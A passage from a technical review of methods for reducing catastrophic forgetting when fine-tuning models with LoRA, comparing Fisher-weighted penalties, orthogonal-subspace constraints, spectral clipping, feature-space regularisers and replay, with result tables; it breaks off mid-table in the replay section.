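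With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, LaLoRA raised the general average from 61.6% to 70.6% and the target score from 34.9% to 40.9%. Plain L2 achieved most of the same improvement in retention, with a general average of 70.0% and a target score of 37.6%. Ordinary LoRA reached its best target accuracy at the seventh pass, so by the end of the run it was forgetting more without learning more. Some of the benefit of both penalties may come from preventing this overtraining. LoRA's learning rate was also chosen by target accuracy alone, so the baseline may not show its best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

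LaLoRA's penalty also acts only on B, although it is described as a penalty on the whole adapter. B starts at zero, so the gradient for A, which is proportional to Bᵀgxᵀ, is zero too, and every entry of A gets a Fisher value of exactly zero. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* reports zero importance for 2,752,512 of the adapter's parameters, which is exactly the number of entries in A for this model and rank.

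An advantage of this is that the cross term is zero when B is zero, so separate penalties on A and B are accurate at the start of training. They become less accurate as A changes, because the importance of an entry in B depends on what A feeds into it. Training can also reduce the penalty without changing the product, by making A larger and B smaller. In the experiments, the entries with zero importance moved 26% further than with ordinary LoRA. LaLoRA held back nearly all of B, not just a few critical entries. The most important tenth of the parameters, all of them in B, moved about 110 times less than with ordinary LoRA, and the remaining entries of B moved 22 times less.

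Another difficulty is that a developer who can't replay the original training data can't compute Fisher values from it either. The LaLoRA experiments instead used a single batch of four examples from each of WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the same benchmarks used to measure forgetting. With only WinoGrande or only ARC-Challenge, forgetting still fell on all three, so the sample doesn't have to match the test exactly. But all three are multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning or school science, and the experiments don't show whether such a sample would protect programming or instruction following.

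Substitute data also weakens the derivation. The gradient of the loss is close to zero on data the model has finished learning, but it may not be on a benchmark where the model could still improve. The LaLoRA paper suggests that companies publish Fisher estimates along with their models. This would solve both problems without releasing the training data, although the estimates would still describe the loss only near the original weights.

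### EWC-LoRA

EWC-LoRA, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, deals with the factorisation problem by penalising the product. It trains only A and B but computes Fisher values for the entries of the full weight matrix. When the model learns a new task, the penalty is

(λ/2) Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(BA)ᵢⱼ²

After each task, the method merges BA into the weights, estimates Fisher values on that task's data, and adds them to 0.9 times the running total from earlier tasks. It can then discard the data and start a new adapter. The number of stored values stays the same however many tasks the model learns.

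However, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs 128 times as many Fisher values as a rank-16 adapter has parameters. In tests on an image model, EWC-LoRA used about 24 gigabytes of memory during training, compared with 18 for ordinary LoRA, but training time hardly changed.

Most of the evidence for EWC-LoRA comes from vision models. Zheng and colleagues took an image classifier, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and used LoRA to teach it new groups of image classes in sequence. These are the average accuracies over all the groups at the end:

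| Image dataset | LoRA | EWC-LoRA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0 | 87.9 | 4.9 |
| DomainNet | 69.8 | 73.5 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9 | 72.9 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 40.0 | 59.9 | 19.9 |

The paper reports an average gain of 8.92 points, although the four differences average 9.1. Either way, more than half of the total gain comes from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard classifiers misclassify them. The average gain on the other three datasets is 5.5 points.

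A further test on CIFAR-100 measured how much the factorisation problem matters. Separate Fisher penalties on A and B, which ignore the cross term, gave a final accuracy of 86.4%, compared with 87.9% for the penalty on the product and 83.0% for no penalty. The simpler method therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from penalising the product, at least for this image model.

The penalty also made new tasks harder to learn. Zheng and colleagues compared the accuracy on each new task with that of a model fine-tuned on that task alone. On ImageNet-R, ordinary LoRA reached 99.6% of that model's accuracy and EWC-LoRA 93.2%. On DomainNet, the figures were 97.9% and 93.8%. Final accuracy still rose, because the model kept more of what it had learned.

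The language experiments were smaller, using three orderings of four tasks from the standard text-classification sequence. Averaged over the orderings, T5-large, an older language model, scored 76.4% with EWC-LoRA and 75.0% with O-LoRA, a method that keeps the adapters for different tasks orthogonal. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 63.1% with EWC-LoRA, 60.0% with O-LoRA, and 60.3% with TreeLoRA, which also trains separate adapters. Ordinary LoRA was not tested, so there is no language figure to compare with the 9-point gain on images. The results show only that EWC-LoRA is competitive with other specialised methods on simple classification.

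They also don't show that it preserves the base model. Unless the developer supplies an estimate from earlier data, the running total of Fisher values starts at zero, so there is no penalty while the model learns the first task. After that, the penalty protects only the tasks in the sequence. The developer could in principle supply an initial estimate for the base model, but that again requires old data or a substitute for it.

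Zheng and colleagues also checked whether Fisher estimates go out of date. As the image model learned more tasks, they recomputed the values for the oldest tasks and compared them with the originals. The overall size of the values fluctuated, and the direction of the accumulated estimate moved further from that of the originals, but the ranking of parameters by importance was more stable. An old estimate therefore still indicates roughly which parameters to protect, but not how strongly. Recomputing the values accurately would require keeping old examples, which a developer could also replay.

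### Keeping updates out of protected directions

Some methods choose a set of directions, known as a subspace, and keep the adapter's change out of it, rather than weighting every parameter. They differ in which directions they choose.

| Method | Directions the new update should avoid | Source of those directions |
|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | The output directions of earlier adapters | The earlier adapters |
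| CLoRA | k input directions and k output directions | Random choice |
| OPLoRA | The k strongest singular directions of W | The pretrained weights |

O-LoRA, which *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) introduced, freezes the adapter for each finished task and adds a new one for the next. As *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) sets out, the new adapter should satisfy

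BᵢᵀBₜ = 0

for every earlier task i, where Bₜ is the new adapter's B matrix. O-LoRA encourages this with a penalty on the sum of the squared entries of BᵢᵀBₜ. The columns of B are the directions in which an adapter can shift a layer's output, so the constraint forces each task's adapter to write in directions that no earlier adapter uses.

The new adapter can still change the output for old inputs. Suppose an earlier adapter writes only along (1, 0) and the new one only along (0, 1). If an old input x gives Aₜx = 2, the new adapter adds (0, 2) to the output. The earlier adapter's contribution is intact, but the next layer receives the sum of the two. The new adapter has no effect on x only if Aₜx = 0, which is a condition on A rather than B.

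The constraint still seems to help. *Controlled Low-Rank Adaptation with Subspace Regularization for Continued Training* gives results for T5-large on two sequences of classification tasks:

| Method | Standard sequence | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| A new adapter for each task, earlier ones frozen | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| CLoRA | 79.0 | 68.1 |
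| Joint training on all tasks | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Freezing the earlier adapters accounts for most of O-LoRA's advantage over a single adapter, and the orthogonality penalty adds another 8 to 9 points. In the same comparison, a version of EWC scored only 50.3 on the standard sequence. Since EWC-LoRA slightly outperformed O-LoRA with the same model on similar tasks, the results of Fisher penalties must depend heavily on how researchers implement and tune them.

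O-LoRA does not protect the base model. Its orthogonality constraint applies only between adapters, so the first task, which has no earlier adapters, is trained with ordinary LoRA. Later adapters can still overlap with the directions that matter to the pretrained weights W.

CLoRA can protect the base model because it doesn't depend on earlier adapters. Before training, it draws k random input directions and k random output directions, with the directions in each set perpendicular to one another. The input directions are the columns of a matrix P, and the output directions are the columns of a matrix Q. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of AP and BᵀQ. When AP is zero, the part of an input along the protected input directions has no effect on the adapter's output, and when BᵀQ is zero, that output has no component along the protected output directions.

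The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 170,000 commonsense questions and measured forgetting with BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Method | Commonsense average | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | not reported | 34.9 | 18.6 |
| LoRA | 79.9 | 26.7 | 14.5 |
| LoRA with plain L2 | 80.8 | 32.9 | 16.6 |
| CLoRA, k = 128 | 80.7 | 30.8 | 12.1 |
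| CLoRA, k = 2,048 | 83.7 | 38.7 | 20.6 |

With k = 2,048, CLoRA was better than LoRA at both learning and retention. It scored higher than the base model on the general tests, so those scores must reflect some useful transfer from the new training as well as retention. With k = 128, CLoRA did worse than LoRA on MMLU-Pro. The comparison with L2 is uneven because the researchers tried five values of k but only two strengths of L2, one of which was so strong that the model couldn't learn.

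Random directions work surprisingly well. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, protecting 2,048 random directions prevents the adapter from acting on, on average, half of the squared length of any given input. This applies equally to new and old inputs, so the method cannot favour old knowledge. Replacing the random directions with the strongest or weakest singular directions of W made only a modest difference in the researchers' tests. CLoRA may therefore work mainly by limiting the adapter's overall effect.

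The largest singular value of the weight change averaged 5.0 with CLoRA at k = 2,048 and 2.1 with L2, but CLoRA's change shifted the layers' outputs only half as much, relative to the size of the inputs. CLoRA therefore doesn't work simply by keeping the weight change small. Its constraint can also interfere with learning. On GSM8K, CLoRA scored 64.6% with k = 128 and 63.5% with k = 256, so the researchers recommended a smaller k for harder tasks.

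*OPLoRA* (2025) uses orthogonal projection to keep the update away from the k strongest singular directions of the pretrained matrix, with k set to 16 or 128. An update orthogonal to both the input and output directions of a singular component leaves that component unchanged.

In one attention matrix of Llama-2-7B, OPLoRA with k = 128 overlapped less with the strongest pretrained directions than the other LoRA methods did. This confirms that the projection works, but it isn't evidence about forgetting, because the method imposes low overlap. An old input normally has components along many directions, and the 128 protected ones are only about 3% of the 4,096 in such a matrix, so the adapter can still change how the model processes the rest of the input. OPLoRA also doesn't limit how strongly the adapter acts in the unprotected directions, so it doesn't rule out intruder dimensions.

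### Limiting or filtering the update

Spectral clipping directly limits the strength of each direction in the adapter. In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) write the adapter as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold its output and input directions and Σ holds their strengths. After each update, their method, SCLoRA, lowers any strength above a ceiling to that ceiling. The ceiling is a chosen quantile of the singular values of W, so it adjusts to the scale of each matrix. A penalty also keeps the directions in U and V close to perpendicular, because the entries of Σ are true singular values only when those directions are perpendicular.

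Training on commonsense questions raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity on general web text from 7.6 to 15.3 with LoRA, but only to 10.7 with SCLoRA, which prevented about 60% of the rise. SCLoRA also scored higher on the commonsense questions, at 81.0% compared with 77.6%. With RoBERTa, SCLoRA improved retention more, but more damage remained. Training on the paraphrase task MRPC reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on pretraining data from 61.6% to 3.8% with LoRA and to 32.0% with SCLoRA.

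Clipping may not account for all of the method's advantage over LoRA. Wi and Park also tested a version with perpendicular directions and trainable strengths but no ceiling. After training on SST-2, a set of film reviews, this version scored 49.7% on the pretraining text, compared with 51.3% for the full method and 32.4% for LoRA, so most of the benefit on this task came from rewriting the adapter in a different form. The ceiling mattered more on MRPC, where the version without it scored only 17.6%.

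Their theoretical argument uses the same quadratic approximation as EWC. Under this approximation, larger singular values in the adapter imply more damage to old knowledge, but the guaranteed damage is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which is the curvature in the least important direction. This eigenvalue is probably close to zero in a large network, so the guarantee is weak and the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

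SLoRA removes parts of the update instead of shrinking it. Yang and colleagues use the similarity between an adapter's directions and those of the base model to decide which components are noise. One variant works during training on a sequence of tasks and the other works afterwards. Neither needs data or gradients from earlier tasks. They report up to 12% higher final accuracy and 29% less forgetting after filtering out more than 30% of the LoRA parameters, though the typical accuracy gain may be much smaller.

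Effective-rank penalties, like the one in the experiments on capacity utilisation, spread an adapter's change over more directions. A common definition of effective rank starts from each singular value's share of the total, pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, and computes

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of their sum and the others 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18, even though the adapter's formal rank is still 4.

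Spreading a change over more directions makes it weaker in each one. A change of total size 1 has a strength of 1 if it lies in a single direction, but only 0.25 in each direction if it is spread equally over 16, because the squares of the strengths must add up to 1. This makes intruder dimensions less likely, which could explain why the penalty reduced forgetting in those experiments. But a change that covers more directions may also affect more of the directions that old abilities depend on, and the penalty does not take into account which ones these are.

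## Protecting the internal features

A penalty on weights controls a model's behaviour only indirectly. Very different weights can compute the same function, as when LoRA's B matrix doubles and its A matrix halves, and a tiny change to one weight can do a lot of damage if its inputs are large. Feature-space regularisation instead penalises differences between the model's activations and those it produced before fine-tuning. The weights can then change freely as long as the activations stay roughly the same.

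### One weight, many features

A feature is anything a model represents in its activations, such as the language of a text or whether it contains a question. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than its activation vectors have dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. This works if only a few features are active at once.

For example, three features fit into two dimensions if they point along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, the activation is (1, 0). Its projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero leaves only the first. But the first coordinate changes when any of the three features becomes active, so a weight that affects this coordinate affects all three features.

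In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) estimated that the median neuron in Gemma-2 9B contributes to between 500 and 1,350 features, depending on the layer. They argue that this limits EWC, because protecting a weight for one concept also restricts the many other concepts that depend on it.

A penalty on weights can block a change that does no harm. Suppose a layer has two weights, a and b. An old input (1, 1) gives the output a + b, and a new input (1, −1) gives a − b. If the new task needs a − b to rise by 2, the model can raise a by 1 and lower b by 1, which leaves a + b unchanged. EWC penalises both changes because the old output is sensitive to each weight separately. A penalty on the old output would be zero, but computing it requires the old input, or something similar, during training.

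### The basic penalty

The simplest feature-space regulariser adds a squared distance to the new task's loss:

L_new(θ) + (λ/N) Σᵢ ‖h(xᵢ; θ) − h(xᵢ; θ₀)‖²

Here h(xᵢ; θ) is the activation vector for input xᵢ at a chosen layer, θ₀ is the set of parameters before fine-tuning, and N is the number of inputs. With LoRA, a developer can compute the original activations at any time by switching the adapter off.

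The choice of inputs matters most because the penalty measures changes only on those inputs. If they resemble the pretraining text, the penalty is close to a direct estimate of the damage under the approximation that Liu and colleagues used to compare optimisers.

This penalty discourages any change in the activations. A looser alternative is to preserve only their geometry, meaning the lengths of the activation vectors and the angles between them. For example, if the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both turn by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), each moves a squared distance of 2, but their lengths and the angle between them stay the same. The turn is harmless if the next layer's weights turn to match, but LoRA normally freezes the output matrix, so turning the activations just before it would change the logits.

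The idea has a longer history in computer vision. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) applied the squared distance to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The method, LDIFS, measures the distance only on the new task's images, so it needs no old data. It includes activations from several layers because preserving only the last layer's was not effective.

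After full fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, CLIP's average accuracy on eight other image tasks fell by 8.7 points. A plain penalty on weight changes reduced the drop to 2.1 points and LDIFS reduced it to 0.3, while accuracy on the house numbers stayed between 96.5% and 97.5%. But Mukhoti and colleagues trained a new classifier on the model's features before each test, so their results show that the information remained in the features, which LDIFS directly protects, but not that the model could still use it without a new classifier.

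### GeRe

In *GeRe*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combined a feature penalty with a small, fixed set of general texts. They took the first 1,000 entries from a file of public pretraining data, with no further selection, and reused them while Llama-3.1-8B learned 15 classification tasks in sequence. The model trained on these texts by predicting the next token, and an extra loss term kept its last-layer activations close to those of the original model.

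The extra term lets activations change within limits. For each coordinate of the activation vector, GeRe computes the mean m and standard deviation σ over the general texts, then classifies each value as high (above m + σ), low (below m − σ) or in between. It penalises a value only if it leaves its original range. If m is 0 and σ is 1, a value that starts at 1.4 can fall to 1.1 without penalty, but a fall to 0.7 adds a penalty of 0.3, the distance back to the threshold. A penalty on the squared distance from the original value would apply to both changes.

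The experiments separate the benefit of the texts from that of the feature term. The table also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the base model's. General ability is the MMLU score, which was 66.5% for the base model. Task scores are averages over all 15 tasks at the end of the sequence. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Training method | MMLU, full | Tasks, full | MMLU, LoRA | Tasks, LoRA |
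|---|---|---|---|---|
| No general texts | 38.3 | 37.5 | 55.8 | 73.4 |
| General texts only | 50.5 | 39.3 | 58.7 | 75.5 |
| Texts and KL penalty | 51.0 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 74.8 |
| Texts and squared distance | 60.7 | 72.6 | 61.7 | 74.9 |
| Texts and GeRe's margin | 60.7 | 74.1 | 65.3 | 75.1 |

With full fine-tuning, the texts alone raised MMLU by 12.2 points but barely raised the task average. Adding the margin raised MMLU by another 10.2 points and the task average by 34.8. Some of the gain in the task average may come from preserving how the model follows instructions. After the model trained on a task whose prompts didn't list the possible answers, its accuracy on similar tasks fell, then recovered when later tasks used the usual prompts.

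LoRA caused much less forgetting than full fine-tuning. The texts raised MMLU by 2.9 points and the margin raised it by another 6.7, to within about a point of the base model. But the task average was 0.5 points lower with the margin than with the texts alone. A margin weight of 100, which worked well with full fine-tuning, reduced the task average under LoRA to 63.9%. O-LoRA scored 55.9% on MMLU, almost the same as ordinary LoRA.

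The margin may add little to a plain feature penalty. With full fine-tuning, the squared distance matched the margin's MMLU score, and its task average was only 1.5 points lower. Under LoRA, the margin seemed 3.6 points better on MMLU, but the gap shrank to 0.1 points (64.6% against 64.5%) when Zhang and colleagues put four general texts into every batch of 64 examples. The comparison with the KL penalty is less even, because they tried several weights for the feature penalties and report only one for the KL penalty.

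The feature term also made training more tolerant of a high learning rate. At ten times the original LoRA learning rate, MMLU scores stayed fairly stable with the feature term, but fell towards 25%, the level of guessing, with the general texts alone or with no general texts. This tolerance would be useful to a developer who can't do many trial runs. However, MMLU was the only test of general ability, so the experiments don't show whether GeRe preserves skills that need longer outputs, such as writing code.

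### PRISM

*PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) divides the difference between two models into three parts: scale, shape and head. Scale is the typical length of the last layer's activation vectors, shape is their arrangement apart from this length, and the head is the output matrix. Ordinary LoRA freezes the output matrix, so the head part is zero.

Let zᵢ be the original activation for token i and zᵢ′ the activation after fine-tuning. Let ρ and ρ′ be the root-mean-square lengths of the two sets of vectors over n tokens. The shape measure is

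Ω = Σᵢ zᵢ·zᵢ′ / (nρρ′)

which is 1 if the vectors have changed only by a common scaling factor. The average squared distance then splits exactly into two terms:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖² = (ρ − ρ′)² + 2ρρ′(1 − Ω)

If a single vector moves from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the squared distance is 25, all of it due to the change in scale. If it moves from (3, 4) to (4, 3) instead, its length stays at 5 and Ω is 24/25, or 0.96. The shape term is then 2 × 25 × 0.04 = 2, which is the whole squared distance.

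Lin and Sun prove that, with a frozen output matrix, the change in loss is at most K times the square root of this average distance, where K is the largest distance between any two tokens' vectors in the output matrix. This limit is too loose to predict how much a model will forget. For one Llama model fine-tuned on TruthfulQA, the limit on the change in MMLU loss was 123, while the actual change was 0.13. The limit can still help rank models by how much they have changed.

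The shape penalty used in training is λ(1 − Ω), measured on 32 fixed sequences. It ignores a change in the scale of the activations but penalises a rotation, so despite its name it preserves more than the relations among them. Lin and Sun describe another version of Ω that would ignore a shared rotation, because it first rotates one set of vectors to match the other as closely as possible. The training penalty omits this step, which is probably the right choice because LoRA freezes the output matrix.

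Lin and Sun compared the penalty with what they call experience replay, but the comparison uses no old data. The 32 sequences come from a held-out part of the new task, and the replay baseline trains on them with the ordinary loss. The table shows the average absolute change in loss on five other benchmarks, so lower is better.

| Model and target task | No penalty | "Replay" of the 32 sequences | Shape penalty |
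|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.843 | 0.764 | 0.681 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ | 0.179 | 0.241 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.263 | 0.282 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B, BBQ | 0.112 | 0.110 | 0.112 |

For Llama on TruthfulQA, the shape penalty reduced the average change by 19%, compared with 9% for the baseline. Most forgetting remained. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the rise in loss fell from 2.58 to 2.12, so the typical probability of a correct token was still about eight times lower than before fine-tuning.

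The result held over three runs, in which forgetting averaged 0.680 with the shape penalty, 0.751 with EWC and 0.815 with no penalty. The model with the shape penalty also had the lowest loss on TruthfulQA, so weaker learning doesn't explain its lower forgetting. Training adapters only on the top 16 of Llama's 32 layers reduced forgetting further, to 0.404. Lin and Sun attribute this to weaker learning, and these models did learn less than those with the shape penalty. But they had slightly lower loss on the target task than ordinary LoRA, with half the forgetting.

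In the other three cases, the shape penalty made little difference. Qwen's activations had barely changed, with Ω already at 0.991 or higher, so there was almost nothing to correct. For Llama on BBQ, a test of social bias, there was more to correct. Ω on the school science questions in ARC had fallen to 0.88, but the loss on those questions had changed by only 0.08. The penalty restored Ω to 0.98, but the change in loss rose to 0.15. Large changes in activations can therefore do little harm, and reversing them can make the model worse.

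### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate the features that overlap in an activation vector. Its encoder turns the vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding one fixed direction for each non-zero number, scaled by that number. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few non-zero numbers. In the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, a perfect encoder would turn (1, 0) into (1, 0, 0).

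Ning and colleagues use a frozen autoencoder to measure what fine-tuning changes. Each feature i has a score mᵢ between 0 and 1 for how strongly the new task uses it, and a score pᵢ for how strongly training should preserve it. If F is the number of features and dᵢ is the average change in feature i, the two penalties are

protect = (1/F) Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, dᵢ − ε)²

guide = (1/F) Σᵢ max(0, δmᵢ − dᵢ)²

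The first penalty applies to a preserved feature only when it changes by more than a tolerance ε. The second, unusually for a regulariser, applies to features that the new task uses when they change by less than a minimum set by δ. In a single-run test on the TRACE sequence, the average final score was 35.1 with neither penalty, 48.0 with the first alone, 38.5 with the second alone, and 53.8 with both.

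There are two variants. The buffer variant saves 200 training sequences from each finished task, together with their activations. At each later training step, it runs four of these sequences through the model and penalises any feature that moves too far from its saved value. The data-free variant saves no old examples or activations.

Ning and colleagues tested whether features are a more selective unit of protection than neurons. They took pairs of tasks, found the top 5% of features and the top 5% of neurons for each task, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the direction of a feature or neuron which of the two tasks it came from. The classifier scored 0.87 to 0.88 for features and 0.50 for neurons, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

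Unlike the important neurons, the important features for different tasks therefore point in distinguishable directions. However, the researchers chose features by how active they were and neurons by their Fisher information, so the two groups differ in selection method as well as unit of measurement.

In a second test, protecting one task's neurons restricted other tasks' features 91% to 96% as much as that task's own features. Protecting the task's features instead lowered the figure to between 43% and 61%. The test measured overlap using the autoencoder's own directions, which probably favours feature protection.

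Neither test shows whether the model forgets less. For that, they trained Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the eight TRACE tasks, and Gemma on ten biomedical tasks. The main rival was the method in *SAE-FD*, which also uses saved activations and a sparse autoencoder. SAE-FD keeps the overall direction of the feature vector fixed, along with the strength of each feature that was active when the activations were saved. These are the average scores over all tasks at the end of each sequence, out of 100:

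| Method | Gemma, TRACE | Llama, TRACE | Gemma, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 37.9 | 55.6 | 48.2 |
| EWC | 52.4 | 56.4 | 47.7 |
| Data-free variant | 53.9 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| Replay of 10% of old examples | 54.2 | not reported | not reported |
| SAE-FD | 56.5 | 59.7 | 51.9 |
| Buffer variant | 55.9 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| O-LoRA | 62.7 | 60.2 | 50.9 |

SAE-FD, the buffer variant and O-LoRA effectively tied on Llama, since the differences between them were smaller than the variation between runs. On Gemma, O-LoRA was clearly best on TRACE and the buffer variant on the biomedical tasks. Because O-LoRA constrains only the weights, these results don't support the claim that protecting features is generally better than protecting weights.

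O-LoRA's lead on TRACE may come from learning the tasks better, though. With Gemma, its average score just after learning each task was 64.8, compared with 56.4 for ordinary LoRA. O-LoRA used a separate rank-32 adapter for each task, whereas the other methods used one rank-256 adapter throughout, and that larger adapter may have been a poor choice for this sequence. O-LoRA also has to store another adapter after every task.

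The buffer variant's clearest advantage over SAE-FD is speed. A training step took 2.3 seconds, compared with 6.5 for SAE-FD and 1.7 for ordinary LoRA. Both methods need a good autoencoder for the model. The public autoencoders for Llama captured only about 57% of the variation in the activations, so Ning and colleagues had to train their own. Their scores cover only the tasks in each sequence, so they measure forgetting of earlier tasks but not loss of the base model's abilities.

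### How much of this is replay

Most of these methods are partly replay, because they run old or general inputs through the model during training and use the results to update the adapter. GeRe includes ordinary replay of general text as well as its feature penalty. The buffer variant and SAE-FD keep examples from every earlier task. Ordinary replay trains the model to predict the correct next token, while these methods train it to reproduce thousands of activation values for every token.

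Matching activations may therefore get more from each stored example than ordinary replay does. On TRACE with Gemma, the buffer variant scored 55.9 with 200 stored sequences per task, while ordinary replay scored 54.2 with 500. This 1.7-point difference is larger than the standard deviation of either method's score across runs (0.9 and 1.4 points). However, the buffer variant needs about 1.4 gigabytes of storage per task, or roughly 7 kilobytes per token, whereas the token itself takes about 4 bytes. Ordinary replay could keep every example from every task in the same space.

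Like replay, these methods depend on how many examples they keep. When *SAE-FD* varied the number of samples stored per task on a Llama-2 model, backward transfer improved from −1.45 points with 50 samples to −0.22 with 400.

LDIFS and PRISM, by contrast, use only examples from the new task. They can work when a change that would damage old abilities also shows up on those examples, but they may miss damage to an ability that the examples never use.

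### The data-free variant

The data-free variant of the sparse-autoencoder method takes the same approach. Before each task, it runs the new training data through the base model to find which features the task uses. During training, it protects all the other features by comparing the current model with the base model on the new data. It stores one 197-kilobyte list of scores per task and uses the list only while training on that task. EWC stored 6.5 gigabytes in the same experiments.

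This variant can't identify which features the earlier tasks needed, so it relies on the assumption that a new task should not change unrelated features. It can detect when new inputs begin to activate an unrelated feature. But if a feature stays inactive on the new inputs, its measured change is zero, even if it no longer activates correctly on old ones.

The data-free variant scored higher than EWC in all three settings, by 1.5 points for Gemma on TRACE, 1.1 for Llama on TRACE and 2.4 on the biomedical tasks. The lead for Gemma on TRACE was within one standard deviation across runs. On Llama, EWC forgot less, with backward transfer of −1.4 points compared with −4.5, and scored lower only because it learned less. The data-free variant therefore seems to perform at least as well as EWC and to need much less storage, but it is clearly worse than the buffer variant, which scored between 2.0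 and 11.9 points higher.

### Whether the sparse directions matter

If superposition is the reason to use an autoencoder, matching its features should work better than matching the raw activations. In *SAE-FD*, matching raw activations with a plain squared distance gave an average TRACE score of 51.3 on Vicuna, a model based on Llama-2, compared with 53.5 for the full method. On Mistral-7B, the scores were 56.8 and 57.1. This difference is too small to mean much, since the full method scored 57.8 on Mistral in another of the paper's comparisons. The effect on retention was clearer, with backward transfer of −3.3 points for raw matching and −1.5 for the full method. But the two methods also use different loss functions, so the autoencoder may not account for all of the improvement.

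Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) tested this more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, although only on image classifiers. Their method, SAGA, trains a new autoencoder after each task on the activations of stored images. For each image, it finds the directions in which a small change to the activation would most affect the autoencoder's features. It saves those directions, discards the autoencoder, and penalises later movement only along the saved directions.

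SAGA works best as an addition to replay. On CIFAR-100, a pretrained classifier reached a final accuracy of 27.6% when the penalty was based only on the latest stored images. Accuracy rose to 51.4% with saved images from every stage of training, and to 76.0% when the model also trained on stored images in the ordinary way. The best conventional replay method reached 63.9%, but used less memory. When the classifier started from random weights, SAGA reached 28.5%, compared with 36.3% for the best replay method.

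The most informative comparison replaced the autoencoder's directions with others at the same overall penalty strength. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, accuracy was 61.4% with the autoencoder's directions, 61.4% with the directions in which the activations varied most, and 61.1% with random directions. On bird photographs, the autoencoder's directions were slightly better than random ones, at 72.6% compared with 70.7%. On CIFAR-100, they beat random directions by 4.4 points but did worse than directions taken from the classifier's output weights. Faber and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder is a useful option but not always the best. On ImageNet-R, at least, random directions worked nearly as well, so almost all of SAGA's benefit must come from replay and from anchoring the activations, whichever directions are used.

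## Replaying stored examples

Penalties on weights and features protect old abilities indirectly, using a stand-in such as the importance of each parameter or the activations on a set of texts. A developer who has kept some of the old training examples can protect those abilities more directly by continuing to train on them. The survey *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) calls replay perhaps the most widely used approach to learning tasks in sequence. It explains that a small amount of old data can be enough because retaining something is usually easier than learning it. Replay also allows for the possibility that new learning leaves old abilities intact. Marek and colleagues point out that a model with enough capacity should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on old data.

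### The procedure

The developer stores some old examples in a buffer, usually picking them at random. If the examples arrive in a stream of unknown length, reservoir sampling gives each one the same chance of ending up in the buffer. If the buffer has room for 100, the developer keeps the first 100 examples, then adds the nth with probability 100/n, replacing a random stored one. After 10,000 examples, each has a 1% chance of being in the buffer. Large tasks then take up most of the space, so some researchers give every task an equal quota instead.

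During training on the new task, each batch (the group of examples behind one update) mixes new examples with old ones from the buffer. The model trains on

L_new(θ) + λL_old(θ)

where L_old is the average loss on the replayed examples and λ sets their weight. The size of the buffer and the share of old examples in each batch are separate choices. A buffer of 200 examples can supply 5% or 50% of every batch, but in the second case the model sees each example ten times as often.

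Old examples can either replace new ones or be added to them. The LoRA baseline in *UniMem* (2026) replaces 10% of the new examples with old ones after the first ten tasks. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept all 2,048 new examples and added 228 old ones, which made up 10% of the total. Replacement would have left 1,843 new examples and 205 old ones. Replacement requires no extra computation, but the model learns from less new data, so part of any improvement in retention may come from weaker learning. Addition avoids this problem but makes training about 11% longer.

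Replay can also keep the old prompts but replace their stored answers. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the current model writes the new answers, and only those that pass a filter are used.

### Why replay works

Let g₁ be the gradient of the new loss and g₀ the gradient of the old loss. Under LoRA, both are gradients with respect to the entries of A and B. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by

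Δθ = −η(g₁ + λg₀)

If the step is small, the old loss changes by approximately g₀·Δθ, which is

−η g₀·g₁ − ηλ‖g₀‖²

The first term is the effect of learning the new task. It raises the old loss if the two gradients conflict, that is, if g₀·g₁ is negative. The second term is the effect of replay. It lowers the old loss whenever g₀ isn't zero, because the squared length of g₀ is then positive.

Suppose g₁ = (3, 1), g₀ = (−2, 1) and η = 0.1. Then g₀·g₁ is −5 and ‖g₀‖² is 5.

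| λ | Combined gradient | Change in old loss | Change in new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
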